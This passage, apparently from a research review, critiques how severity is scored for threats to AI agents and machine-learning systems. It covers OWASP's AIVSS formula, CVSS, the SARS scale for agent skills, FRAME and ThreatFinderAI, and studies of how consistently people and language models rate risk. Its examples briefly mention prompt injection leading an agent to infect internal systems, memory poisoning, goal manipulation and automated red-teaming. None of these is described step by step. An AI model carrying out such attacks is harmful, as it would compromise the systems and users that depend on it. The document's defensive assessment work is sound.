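Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. For the e-mail attack, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 0.57, so the score is 9.27, which rounds to 9.3.

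The single answer about defences can change the score more than all ten features combined. Because the CVSS score is already 8.7 out of 10, the features can add at most 1.3 points. Strong defences would multiply the score by 0.67, reducing it from 9.3 (Critical) to 6.2 (Medium). OWASP requires evidence that such defences work, but it calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments.

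When a flaw has a low CVSS score, most of its final score can come from the agent's features. A flaw that CVSS scores at 0 would still get 10 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 6.3 if the agent had no defences and its ratings added up to 6.5. The same flaw in a system with none of the features would get 0. OWASP accepts this and advises teams to restrict the agent when most of the score comes from the uplift. But a team that reads the result as the severity of the flaw could spend its time on the wrong repair.

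OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells teams not to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. But the formula adds and multiplies ordinal ratings, so the scores depend on the choice to place "partial" halfway between "none" and "full".

### Ten examples in two severity bands

OWASP scores one example of each of its ten main risks for AI agents. The table compares these scores with the results of a December 2025 survey in which project contributors ranked the risks.

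| Risk in the example | CVSS | AIVSS | Place in the contributors' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of a coordinating agent | 9.4 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Misuse of tools | 9.4 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 | First |
| Compromised software supply chain | 9.3 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | Low |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Unsafe control of critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 | Near the top |
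| Manipulation of memory | 5.8 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Untraceable actions | 5.3 | 8.3 | Low |
| Manipulation of goals | 2.1 | 7.1 | Near the top |

CVSS spreads the examples across all four bands from Low to Critical, whereas AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. A team that follows OWASP's advice to ignore differences within a band would therefore learn less from AIVSS about which of them to treat first.

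AIVSS hardly changes the CVSS ranking in these examples, although OWASP says it can reshuffle it significantly. Only one of the 45 pairs, cascading failures and impersonation, swaps places. The agents' ratings add up to between 6.5 and 9.5 in every example, so all the low CVSS scores rise towards 10. If two flaws affect the same agent and have the same multipliers, AIVSS keeps their CVSS order and only narrows the gap. With a sum of 7.5 and a working exploit, a one-point difference in CVSS becomes 0.27 points in AIVSS.

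Prompt injection appears at both ends of the table. In the tool misuse example, an attacker injects instructions that make an agent infect internal systems. In the goal manipulation example, repeated injections make an assistant give inaccurate answers. A team that lists the threat only as "prompt injection" could justify a CVSS score of 2.1 or 9.4, depending on the consequences it imagines.

The contributors' ranking also differs from the AIVSS scores, with goal manipulation near the top of the ranking but at the bottom by score. The contributors ranked general risks, while the scores are for particular scenarios, so this difference does not show that AIVSS contradicts them. They may have pictured much worse cases of goal manipulation than an assistant that gives inaccurate answers.

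The survey does not test consistency either, and OWASP reports no experiment in which several assessors independently score the same flaw with AIVSS. It does report that the average ratings of the ten risks spanned only 31% of the possible range, which it takes as support for treating the risks as closely connected. But the narrow span may instead reflect disagreement among the contributors, because conflicting rankings pull the averages towards the middle. If everyone had ranked the ten risks in the same order, the averages would have run from 1 to 10 and spanned the whole range.

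OWASP's examples show where assessors could disagree. OWASP describes the ten features as properties of the agent, but some of its example ratings are based on the attack. In the example of untraceable actions, the agent gets 0 for natural language because a programming error caused the missing logs. An assessor who followed the description literally would consider whether natural language drives the agent's actions, and might give it 1. If she also rated context as 1 instead of 0, the score would rise from 8.3 to 9.2 and the severity from High to Critical.

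### Fifty-six attacks with similar scores

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) compared four established systems on 56 attacks against language models. The systems were CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC, a decision tree that helps an organisation decide how urgently to act on a flaw. There were eight attacks of each of seven types: two kinds of jailbreak, prompt injection, evasion, membership inference, model extraction and poisoning.

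Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) answered the questions separately. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the answers, rounded them, and reviewed the models' reasoning. They then measured how much the answers to each question varied across the attacks.

Variation in the numerical ratings in DREAD and OWASP was measured with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the categories in CVSS and SSVC, it was measured with entropy, which is 0 if every attack gets the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. For example, if half of the attacks were "Network" and half "Local", the entropy would be 1 bit. If 50 were "Network" and six "Local", it would be about 0.49 bits.

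The scores varied little between attacks. Questions about specific technical circumstances and questions with fixed sets of answers, such as those in CVSS, were especially poor at distinguishing the attacks, while more general questions did better. For example, most attackers reach an online chatbot over a network, whether they want it to write an insult or reveal a patient's records, so answering "Network" for CVSS's Attack Vector metric does not help a team rank the two attacks.

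If a scoring system gave every attack a 7, or assessors rated every threat "High", the ratings would be useless for ranking. Low variation of this kind is a failure to distinguish between threats, though it may look like consistency.

Low variation between attacks does not even show that the assessors agree. In an invented example, three models rate the damage from two attacks:

| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
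|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Model extraction | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The averages are identical, although models 1 and 3 disagree completely. Averaging and rounding could have hidden similar disagreement among the real models. The attacks seem unlikely to be equally severe, since they range from jailbreaks to poisoned training data, but if they were, similar scores would be correct.

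Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine known software flaws. The models' combined CVSS answers fully matched the published ones for seven flaws, but their SSVC answers fully matched for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. That is plausible where attackers have stopped exploiting a flaw, but less so where the disagreement was over whether an attacker gains total or partial control. The published CVSS answers were also years old, so they may have been in the models' training data. The check is therefore weak evidence that the models can score new attacks on language models, for which no published answers exist.

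### Agent skills scored with CVSS and SARS

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, compared CVSS 4.0 with a scale of their own, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS). They applied both to skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new instructions and tools. A language model reads each skill without running it and answers five SARS questions on a scale from 0 to 3:

- how easily someone's text can take over the skill's instructions
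- how sensitive the data is
- how hard the skill's actions are to undo
- how far the harm can spread
- how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others

SARS = (2 × instructions + 1.5 × data + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × spread + 2 × combination) ÷ 2.7

One worked example is a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes the messages it finds. Its ratings are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, which give a score of 19.5 ÷ 2.7 = 7.2, or High. But the 1 for spread conflicts with the written scale, where 1 means harm to a team. Hossain and colleagues explain that the harm stays within the user's own mailbox, which their scale defines as 0. With a 0, the score would be 6.5, or Medium.

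The next table covers skills from a labelled set of 78 malicious and 22 harmless ones. For each type of problem, it gives the average CVSS score and a SARS score calculated from the average answers to the five questions.

| Type of problem | CVSS | SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.65 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.34 |
| Abuse of privileges | 4.08 | 6.20 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.67 |
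| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.19 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.09 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.11 |

Hossain and colleagues emphasise data exposure and supply-chain problems, which CVSS places in the Low band although the language model judged the skills suspicious. They argue that CVSS misses harm that comes from a skill's written instructions, because it has no question about how easily someone can hijack them. The gap is real, but it concerns the level of the scores much more than their order. Both systems rank the first five types identically, and only the last two swap places, with SARS scores that differ by 0.02. A team that treats everything rated Medium or above would make different decisions with the two systems. A team that starts at the top of the list and works down would barely notice the change. (Individual skills may differ more than these averages.)

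On the project's public leaderboard, the difference is reversed at the top of the scale. Among 1,299 evaluations, CVSS rated 164 skills High or Critical, compared with 48 for SARS. One skill that controls a Windows desktop got the maximum of 10.0 from CVSS but 8.0 from SARS. The higher CVSS ratings may be partly due to the language model's instructions, which fix two CVSS answers for every skill, "Network" for Attack Vector and "Low" for Attack Complexity, and both raise the score. It is therefore misleading to call either system generally stricter.

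### Different questions or different assessors?

A study can separate the effect of the questions from that of the assessors only if several assessors each apply both systems to the same threats. Suppose two assessors score the e-mail attack and disagree only about whether the mailbox's owner has to do anything. Assessor 1 answers "None" for User Interaction because they think the assistant reads new messages by itself. Assessor 2 answers "Passive" because they think the owner first has to ask for a summary of the inbox.

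| Assessor | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

AIVSS gives a higher score than CVSS for each assessor, by 0.6 and 1.3 points. But someone who compared assessor 1's CVSS score (8.7) with assessor 2's AIVSS score (8.4) might conclude that AIVSS is more lenient. In this example, the assessors' disagreement over one fact about the assistant changes the scores more, on average, than the choice of scoring system does.

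OWASP's examples keep the scenario fixed and add the questions about the agent, so they show the effect of those questions. Each example has only one set of answers, so they cannot show how assessors differ. Mansour Bahar and Wazan used the same three models for all four systems, so their study also allows a comparison of the systems, although its averages do not show how much the models disagreed. If all four systems distinguish the attacks poorly, the cause could be the questions or a tendency of these models to give similar answers to everything.

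Lambros and Wilson compared an expert vote with incident records. These differ in both respects, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains a gap between them. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records. OWASP gave the vote 75% of the weight in its final list.

SkillVetBench comes closest to separating the effect of the scoring system from the effect of the assessor. In each evaluation, one language model answers both the CVSS and the SARS questions, so a difference between the two scores does not come from a change of assessor. Hossain and colleagues also had four models apply SARS to the labelled set. The average score ranged from 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B to 5.57 with a small Llama model, a difference of almost four points on the same questions. On the leaderboard, each model's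 average SARS score was only 0.5 to 2.1 points above its average CVSS score. For these models, the choice of assessor could affect the score more than the choice of scoring system.

Average scores alone do not show how far the models agree about particular skills. Qwen2.5-32B and a mid-sized Llama model had nearly the same average SARS score on the labelled set, 5.06 and 4.99, but Qwen flagged 95% of the skills as vulnerable and Llama flagged 78%. On the leaderboard, one model carried out 979 of the evaluations and the others about 100 each, so their averages may differ partly because they evaluated different skills. Comparing scores skill by skill would give a firmer answer, but it would not show how human assessors differ, because every assessor in the comparison is a language model.

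## Have assessors of machine-learning threats been shown to agree?

There is only limited evidence that assessors of machine-learning threats agree. The clearest comes from Aviv and colleagues' experiment on shopping agents, in which people working separately mostly arrived at the same severity band. But those assessors answered narrow questions, and a formula determined the band. FRAME and ThreatFinderAI ask people to judge the size of the harm themselves. Neither method's published evaluation reports separate severity ratings of the same threat by different people, so the evaluations do not show whether a second person would give similar answers.

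### Six systems and one panel of experts

*FRAME* describes tests on six machine-learning systems in use at different organisations. Developers and researchers filled in the questionnaire for a system they worked closely with, and FRAME produced a ranked list of attacks. The same people then said whether they agreed that the top attacks were the most significant risks to their system. Finally, three specialists in attacks on machine learning read a description of the system and the attacker, looked at FRAME's output, discussed the case and filled in one feedback form together.

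On that form, the specialists rated the accuracy of the whole ranking from 1 to 10. They also rated each of the top five attacks, once for the accuracy of its score and once for its relevance to the system.

| System | Accuracy of the ranking | Accuracy of the top five scores (average) | Relevance of the top five (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | 9 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Malware filter for e-mail | 9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
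| Traffic steering in a mobile network | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ranking of product photos | 8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Control of a satellite's beams | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Relevance of products in a shop's search | 8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |

The ranking as a whole averaged 9 out of 10. The owners of all six systems also agreed with FRAME's priorities, although for the product photos the reported agreement covers only the top three of the five attacks.

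These are good marks, but the specialists did not rate the attacks independently of one another or of FRAME's output. *FRAME* nevertheless presents their view as "independent agreement".

### One rating from three people

A joint rating can hide disagreement, just as an average can. Three experts who each privately choose 9 will settle on 9, but so may three who start at 10, 9 and 5. The expert who started at 5 may have changed her mind because a colleague pointed out something she had missed, or she may have given way to two confident people. Nobody can calculate an agreement coefficient from the joint ratings alone.

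Discussion is a sensible way to reach a decision and may well have made the marks more accurate. The researchers could have kept the discussion and still measured agreement by asking each specialist to write down a mark beforehand.

### Seeing the output first

The specialists knew FRAME's scores before they gave their own opinion. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, so the marks may be higher than if the specialists had first ranked the attacks themselves.

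Even an expert who resists this pull may accept a wide range of scores. Suppose she considers anything from 5 to 8 reasonable for the main evasion attack on the review model. She would call FRAME's score of 5.984 accurate, but she would also have accepted a 7.5 if another owner's answers had produced it. She would rate both questionnaires highly even though the two owners disagreed.

One way to check for this is to mix in altered rankings, for example with the first and fourth attacks swapped, without telling the experts which are genuine. If the altered rankings also scored about 9, the high marks would be weak evidence for the genuine rankings.

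The specialists also made criticisms, which makes their marks more credible. They thought FRAME covered privacy only partially for the product photos. They also suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system may notice an attacker who sends thousands. For the shop's search system, they gave the reconstruction of training data only 2 out of 10 for relevance, although FRAME ranked it among the top five attacks. This is little evidence against the ranking, since FRAME had also given the attack a low risk score of about 1.5 out of 10.

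### Owners who checked their own answers

The owners' agreement is weaker evidence than the specialists' marks, because FRAME had calculated each list from the owners' answers. An owner who rates wrong outputs "Very High" and a data leak "Low" will probably get a list with wrong outputs at the top, and will recognise her priorities in it. Her approval suggests that the formulas have not badly distorted her answers, but it doesn't show whether a colleague would have answered the same way.

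The satellite system shows how much a second respondent could change the scores. Its model decides which beams to switch on, and the attacker controls a group of infected devices that send traffic to the system. The last column assumes that a second owner gives the same answers as the first, except that he rates wrong outputs one level lower when the attacker picks the inputs. With either of the evenly spaced codings used earlier for FRAME, this lowers the score of each evasion attack by at least 20%.

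| Attack | Published score | Score with the second owner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by varying the traffic and watching the result | 7.389 | 5.91 or less |
| Poisoning with traffic that looks legitimate | 6.410 | 6.410 |
| Evasion with traffic tuned on a substitute model | 6.350 | 5.08 or less |
| Slowing the model with traffic tuned by measuring delays | 6.127 | 6.127 |
| Slowing the model with traffic tuned on a substitute model | 6.001 | 6.001 |

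The attack that ranked first falls to fourth at best. The real owners might have endorsed either list, because they described attacks on integrity and availability as the most critical risks, and each list contains both kinds.

For reasons of confidentiality, the researchers did not publish the answers to the questionnaires, so nobody outside the study can ask another developer the same questions and compare. The study itself offered a good opportunity. If two developers of each system had answered the 11 severity questions separately, the six systems would have produced 66 pairs of ratings, more than twice the minimum of 30 that McHugh recommends for kappa. (Pairs from the same two people are not fully independent, so the real precision would be somewhat lower than that number suggests.)

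### Agreement about which threats exist

The user study of ThreatFinderAI compared people's work with a reference, but it tested whether they could find threats, not rate them. Von der Assen and colleagues first had four experts build a threat model of a healthcare platform that collects clinical data and trains models on it. Two of the experts specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They worked together and identified 44 threats.

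Seven other people then watched a video tutorial, received information about the platform and modelled it with ThreatFinderAI. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. Two had master's degrees in data science, three had studied software or information systems, one had studied pharmacy and one had studied law.

The four experts reviewed the results. The participants had chosen the same assets and security properties as the experts, but only four of the seven had found every relevant threat: both data scientists, one of the software graduates and the pharmacist. Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that participants effectively identified all potential threats, but this is true only of those four.

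ThreatFinderAI's catalogue also made it easier to find every threat, because its 96 entries include all those that the experts identified. A participant who accepted the whole catalogue would have missed none of them, but would have included 52 threats (54%) that were not in the experts' model. The researchers acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but do not report how many surplus threats each participant kept. The experts who reviewed the participants' models had also written the reference model, so they may have been inclined to see it as the correct one.

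The user study did not compare impact estimates. Loss estimates appear only in the separate law-firm case study, which gives a single range for each impact, so it is unknown whether a second adviser at the firm would also have put the highest loss from one event at 500,000 francs. The user study covers a necessary first step, because two people have to recognise the same threat before anyone can compare their severity ratings. But if both list a leak of patient records, one may still rate it "Medium" and the other "Very High".

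### A red-teaming study without an agreement figure

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment*, describe a method that generates such attacks automatically, and they score the severity of each weakness from 1 to 10. They list inconsistent judgement among experts as a problem with manual testing. They report measuring agreement among annotators but give no figure, so readers cannot tell whether different experts would give the same weakness similar scores.

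Two experts independently confirmed each of the 47 weaknesses that the method found. This does not show how often they agreed, because a weakness was listed only if both confirmed it. Any candidates they disagreed about would be missing. Confirming that a weakness exists is also different from agreeing on how severe it is. The results need further caution because Wei and colleagues describe their main target, GPT-OSS-20B, as a hypothetical model, although a real model has that name.

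Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study of 56 attacks does not supply a figure for people either, because its assessors were language models.

### Why specialists might disagree about these threats

There are several reasons to expect assessors to disagree about machine-learning threats in particular. There is evidence that most of these difficulties exist, but it is still conjecture that they lead two people to rate the severity of the same threat differently.

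There is good evidence across systems that the harm depends on how people use the model's outputs. FRAME gives the same risk score, 7.48, to evasion of the e-mail filter and to evasion of the model that ranks product photos. Evading the filter lets malware reach somebody's inbox, while evading the ranking model makes an unsuitable photo, perhaps with an advertising banner, the main picture of a product. Each owner judged the attack by its effect on their own system. A security manager responsible for both might consider the malware far worse.

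In Grosse and colleagues' survey, respondents' judgements of a threat also depended on how they used their models. This was the most common reason for calling model stealing irrelevant (13 replies). One of these respondents explained that an outsider without knowledge of the field could hardly interpret the model's results. Three others replaced their models so often that an old copy would be worth little.

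These comparisons involve different systems, so they do not show that two people at one company would disagree. Such disagreement is plausible, however, when a company uses one model for several purposes. A developer may think of the product she built the model for, while a colleague thinks of another department that relies on its outputs.

**Nobody knows how often the attacks would succeed in practice.** FRAME's success rates come from academic experiments, and in 52% of the records the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which an outsider rarely has. Digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones, so a result obtained on a computer may not hold with a real camera. More than 80% of the records concern attacks on integrity and only 4% concern attacks on availability, so an assessor has few experiments to consult on whether someone could slow down a model.

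In principle, this should not affect severity ratings, because the assessor assumes that the attack succeeds. It might still affect them, though this is conjecture. One assessor might picture an attack that works every time, while another pictures one that works only occasionally and so does less damage. Stating the number of successful attempts in the question would separate this disagreement from a disagreement about harm.

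The categories of attack overlap, and there is direct evidence that respondents confused them. Grosse and colleagues described evasion, which alters the inputs to a finished model, but five of the replies that dismissed it referred to training data. When asked about membership inference, one respondent described users trying out different comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter, which is closer to evasion. Another six replies called evasion relevant but treated it as something other than a security problem, such as a model that had learned its training data too closely.

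The survey may have caused some of the confusion, because respondents saw only a short description of each attack and not its name. But FRAME's questions could also cause confusion. FRAME counts poisoned data that makes a shop's search results worse in general as an attack on availability, and a hidden trigger that favours one seller's products as an attack on integrity. An owner could reasonably regard both as wrong search results. If she thinks of the hidden trigger when she answers the availability question, she will be rating a different attack from a colleague who reads it as intended. No study described here measured how often this happens with severity questions.

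Researchers in the field do not always classify such material the same way either. Two of the survey's authors separately labelled the reasons respondents gave for calling attacks relevant or irrelevant, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 depending on the question. These values measure agreement on how to categorise free-text replies, not on how to rate severity on a scale.

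**There is partial evidence that owners and security specialists weigh different losses.** The owners of the e-mail filter gave more weight to privacy than expected, which *FRAME* traced to privacy regulations and the sensitive content of e-mails. The three specialists also considered the privacy attacks critical, but gave them slightly lower marks for relevance because an attacker who sends many queries is easier to notice. The owners were thinking about the consequences of a leak, while the specialists were thinking about the chance of catching the attacker. The size of the difference is unknown because the specialists gave joint marks and never answered the severity questions.

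Grosse and colleagues found some support for this in a larger group. Respondents who reported knowing more about attacks on machine learning tended to be more concerned about individual attacks. The 15 respondents from security companies also rated the relevance of hidden triggers, evasion and membership inference differently from the other respondents. The 18 respondents from healthcare did not differ significantly from the others on membership inference, although many healthcare models learn from patients' records. These groups were small, and respondents had their own organisations in mind, so the differences may reflect the organisations' systems as well as the people rating them.

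Within one organisation, the owner who fills in the questionnaire and the security team that acts on the result could differ in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a product manager rates the theft of a model "Very High" because a competitor with a copy could undercut her prices, while a security engineer rates it "Low" because no customer data leaves the company. Testing for such a difference would require both to rate the same described theft without seeing each other's answers.

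## Do language models rate severity more consistently than people?

When filling in the same questionnaire, language models seem to agree with one another more than people do, but they sometimes agree on ratings that people would reject. "Consistently" here can mean that a model repeats its own rating, that different models give the same rating, or that models' ratings match people's.

A language model can give the same severity rating every time and still disagree with every human rater. The model chooses each word using a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of zero, it nearly always picks the most probable word, so the same question gets nearly the same answer, whether or not that answer is good. Suppose a model rates the theft of a hospital's diagnostic software "Low" in all 100 runs, while every member of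 staff who knows what the software cost rates it "High". The model has perfect intra-rater agreement but no agreement with those staff.

### Repeated runs

The closest test to a severity questionnaire is in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026). They wrote 18 questions about a fictional supplier's security, such as whether it keeps a software inventory, and the supplier's answers. Assessors rated the risk behind each answer from 0 to 10. Five models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1) each did this five times in separate conversations.

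The researchers describe the models as consistent across runs but publish only each rating's average over five runs. Five identical ratings in whole or half points would average to a whole or half point, but 71 of the 90 averages are neither. For example, DeepSeek's average of 0.6 for one question could come from three 1s and two 0s. Unless the models used finer fractions, most ratings changed at least once in five runs, though perhaps only slightly.

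*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured repeatability directly, but for school essays. Twelve models marked 2,377 essays, usually three times each. One or two runs were enough to produce a score that the same model would give again, or nearly so. Averaging more runs did not make the scores more accurate, because it removes chance variation but not a model's tendency to mark high or low. On one set of essays, the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

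Marks also differed by up to 133 points between older and newer versions of the same models. A company that repeats its threat questionnaire after a year could therefore get different ratings just because the supplier has updated the model.

High repeatability can also reflect a large number of easy cases. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a model searched the same software for flaws ten times and gave 93.1% of the 8,115 candidates the same verdict every time. But of the 243 places it reported at least once, only 56 appeared in all ten runs. The 93.1% figure is high largely because the model dismissed most candidates every time.

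### Agreement between models

Pinto and colleagues also gave their questionnaire to 50 professionals in security and information technology. For each question, the standard deviation was between 2.1 and 2.7 points among the professionals' ratings and at most 1.2 among those of the five models. The published figures imply a single-rating ICC for absolute agreement of roughly 0.05 for the professionals and 0.62 for the models.

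The professionals' figure is low partly because the supplier's answers were nearly all reassuring, which left few real differences to detect. The models rated the same answers, so this alone doesn't explain the gap. But the models had two advantages. Each model's figure is an average of five runs, and their ratings clustered near the bottom of the scale, where there is little room to differ.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) found a similar pattern for online comments. When rating how insulting a comment was, people had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 and nine models had one of 0.84. For how humiliating it was, the values were 0.64 and 0.82. But models do not always agree this well. The four models that scored agent skills for Hossain and colleagues differed by almost four points in their average severity ratings.

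Agreement between models is also weaker evidence that a rating is correct than agreement between people who work separately. Developers train many models on much of the same public text, including vulnerability databases and security blogs. If that text exaggerates the severity of one kind of attack, several models may overrate it, and a second model's rating then adds little to the first.

### Six models with the same errors

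Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, tested how often models make the same mistakes. They gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 software flaws from the public CVE list and asked them to answer the eight CVSS 3.1 questions for each flaw. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. The researchers withheld each flaw's catalogue number because a trial showed that models used it to recall the published answers.

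The table compares the models with a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers also trained a program to combine all six models' answers, and the last column shows its gain over the best single model on a fifth of the records.

| CVSS metric | Most common answer | Weakest model | Best model | Gain from combining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 79.0% | 89.4% | 1.03 |
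| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% | 0.24 |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% | 0.80 |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 75.2% | 89.0% | 0.19 |
| Scope | 67.8% | 69.5% | 76.7% | 3.08 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 56.5% | 76.1% | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 55.7% | 78.1% | 0.39 |
| Availability | 39.7% | 51.1% | 68.0% | 0.29 |

GPT-5 was the best model on every metric except Attack Vector, where Gemini led. GPT-5's average accuracy was 79%, compared with 57% for the simple rule. The other five models did worse than the rule on Attack Complexity.

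An accuracy of 79% per metric does not mean that 79% of the scores are right, because a score depends on eight answers. If GPT-5's errors were unrelated to one another, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. (The true share is probably higher, since errors tend to fall on the same badly described flaws.)

For Availability, all six models were wrong on 28.7% of the flaws. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on about 0.4%. The 28.7% figure may be unreliable, because the paper also reports that all six models were wrong on Attack Complexity for 17.9% of the flaws but that GPT-5 was wrong for only 15.3%, which is impossible if both figures cover the same records. Even so, a much smaller overlap for Availability would still be far above chance.

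Combining the six models by vote raised the average accuracy by only about one point, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that all the models make. They may share errors because they were trained on similar text, or because the descriptions, half of which have no more than 271 characters, often omit facts such as what access the attacker needs. Jafarikhah and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because when they asked GPT-4o about its errors, its answers mentioned missing information. But a model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, and longer descriptions did not lead to noticeably better answers.

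### Accuracy against scores that people assigned

A third possible cause is that some of the answers counted as errors are not mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the published one, but people also disagree about what the published answer should be. When Wunder and colleagues' participants judged Scope, about 60% gave one answer and 40% the other. If one of those participants, chosen at random, had supplied the published answer, an assessor who always gave the majority answer would match it about 60% of the time, and nobody could do better without knowing who had scored the flaw.

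Published scores conflict. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) mentions a flaw that scores 8.8 in the NVD and 5.5 in the database of Snyk, a security company. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that scoring tendencies vary with the type of organisation issuing the score. A model could therefore appear more accurate by learning the habits of whichever organisations score the most flaws. Reference scores can also change over time, and according to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one benchmark for predicting CVSS scores gives no date for the reference scores it uses.

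Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, discuss a report that an application let users change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. Huntr, a platform that rewards people for finding flaws in AI and machine-learning software, lists the flaw at 8.1 (High), while the NVD lists it at 3.5 (Low). Claude Opus 5.5 scored it 6.1 (Medium), which is too low by Huntr's rating and too high by the NVD's. The two sources disagreed about three of the four reports that the researchers examined this way. Feng and colleagues note that no benchmark records how far independent assessors disagree about the same report, so a model's errors cannot be separated from disagreement among people.

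### Lower than people, or higher

In Pinto and colleagues' study, the models' average rating was 1.94 and the professionals' was 3.60. Each model's ratings rose and fell broadly with the professionals' averages, with correlations from 0.63 for Claude to 0.86 for Gemini, but a correlation ignores the difference in level. A team that treats everything rated 3 or above would do much less if it used the models. (ChatGPT came closest to the professionals, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the less experienced ones.)

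The models gave lower ratings than the professionals. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the data don't establish this, because the supplier is fictional and nobody knows the right answers. The professionals also disagreed widely with each other. If their ratings followed a bell curve, two professionals chosen at random would differ by about 2.75 points on average, more than the 1.66-point gap between the models and the group.

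Feng and colleagues found errors in the other direction. They gave 240 Huntr reports to eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with four styles of prompt. Every model, with every prompt style, scored at least 45% of the reports higher than Huntr did. The best combinations of model and prompt style put 49.6% of the reports in the right severity band, while always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.2%. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 "Low" reports.

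The researchers attribute the high scores to how people write such reports. An author who hopes for a reward may write that a flaw "could lead to" a takeover, and the models scored the takeover as though it had happened. In the other study, the supplier described its own defences favourably, and the models gave low ratings. Both results would make sense if the tone of a text influenced the models' ratings, although neither study tested this. The same weakness would matter for a threat model, because a system's owner writes the description and may make the system sound safer than it is.

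*Scalable Delphi* (2026) is closer to threats from AI, but it concerns probability rather than severity. Two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop malware with a language model's help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, less than the two panels differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, 12.8 points away from the same panel's, but ranked the tasks in the same order.

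Comparisons of this kind can unfairly favour a model when it is compared with a group's consensus while people are compared with each other. In *K-Bench* (2026), two clinicians chose the same severity for a suicide risk in 65.7% of cases, while a model matched the clinicians' consensus in 77.5%. A consensus varies less than one person's opinion, so another clinician would probably also have matched it more often than the two clinicians matched each other. If clinicians choose between two levels and each is independently right 80% of the time, two of them will agree in 68% of cases, but one clinician will agree with the majority of three others in 74%.

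### New scales and rearranged reports

A model can also rate the same threat differently when the scale changes. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked five models to rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales, with ranges such as 0 to 10 and −5 to +5. The researchers converted the ratings to a common range and divided it into three equal categories. Changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of the texts into another category.

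Toxicity is probably the closest of the three to severity, since it also runs from none to a great deal. Its ratings were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, and detailed written criteria did not make them more stable. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but chance would not explain why models put many more texts in the most toxic category when the scale included negative numbers. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which negative numbers also affected people's ratings: people used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10.

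Reversing the order of the answer options may matter less. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models, compared models' average results with the options in normal and reversed order. The correlation was 0.93 when models had to pick an option and 0.73 when they answered freely. These correlations are between averages, so individual answers could have changed without lowering them.

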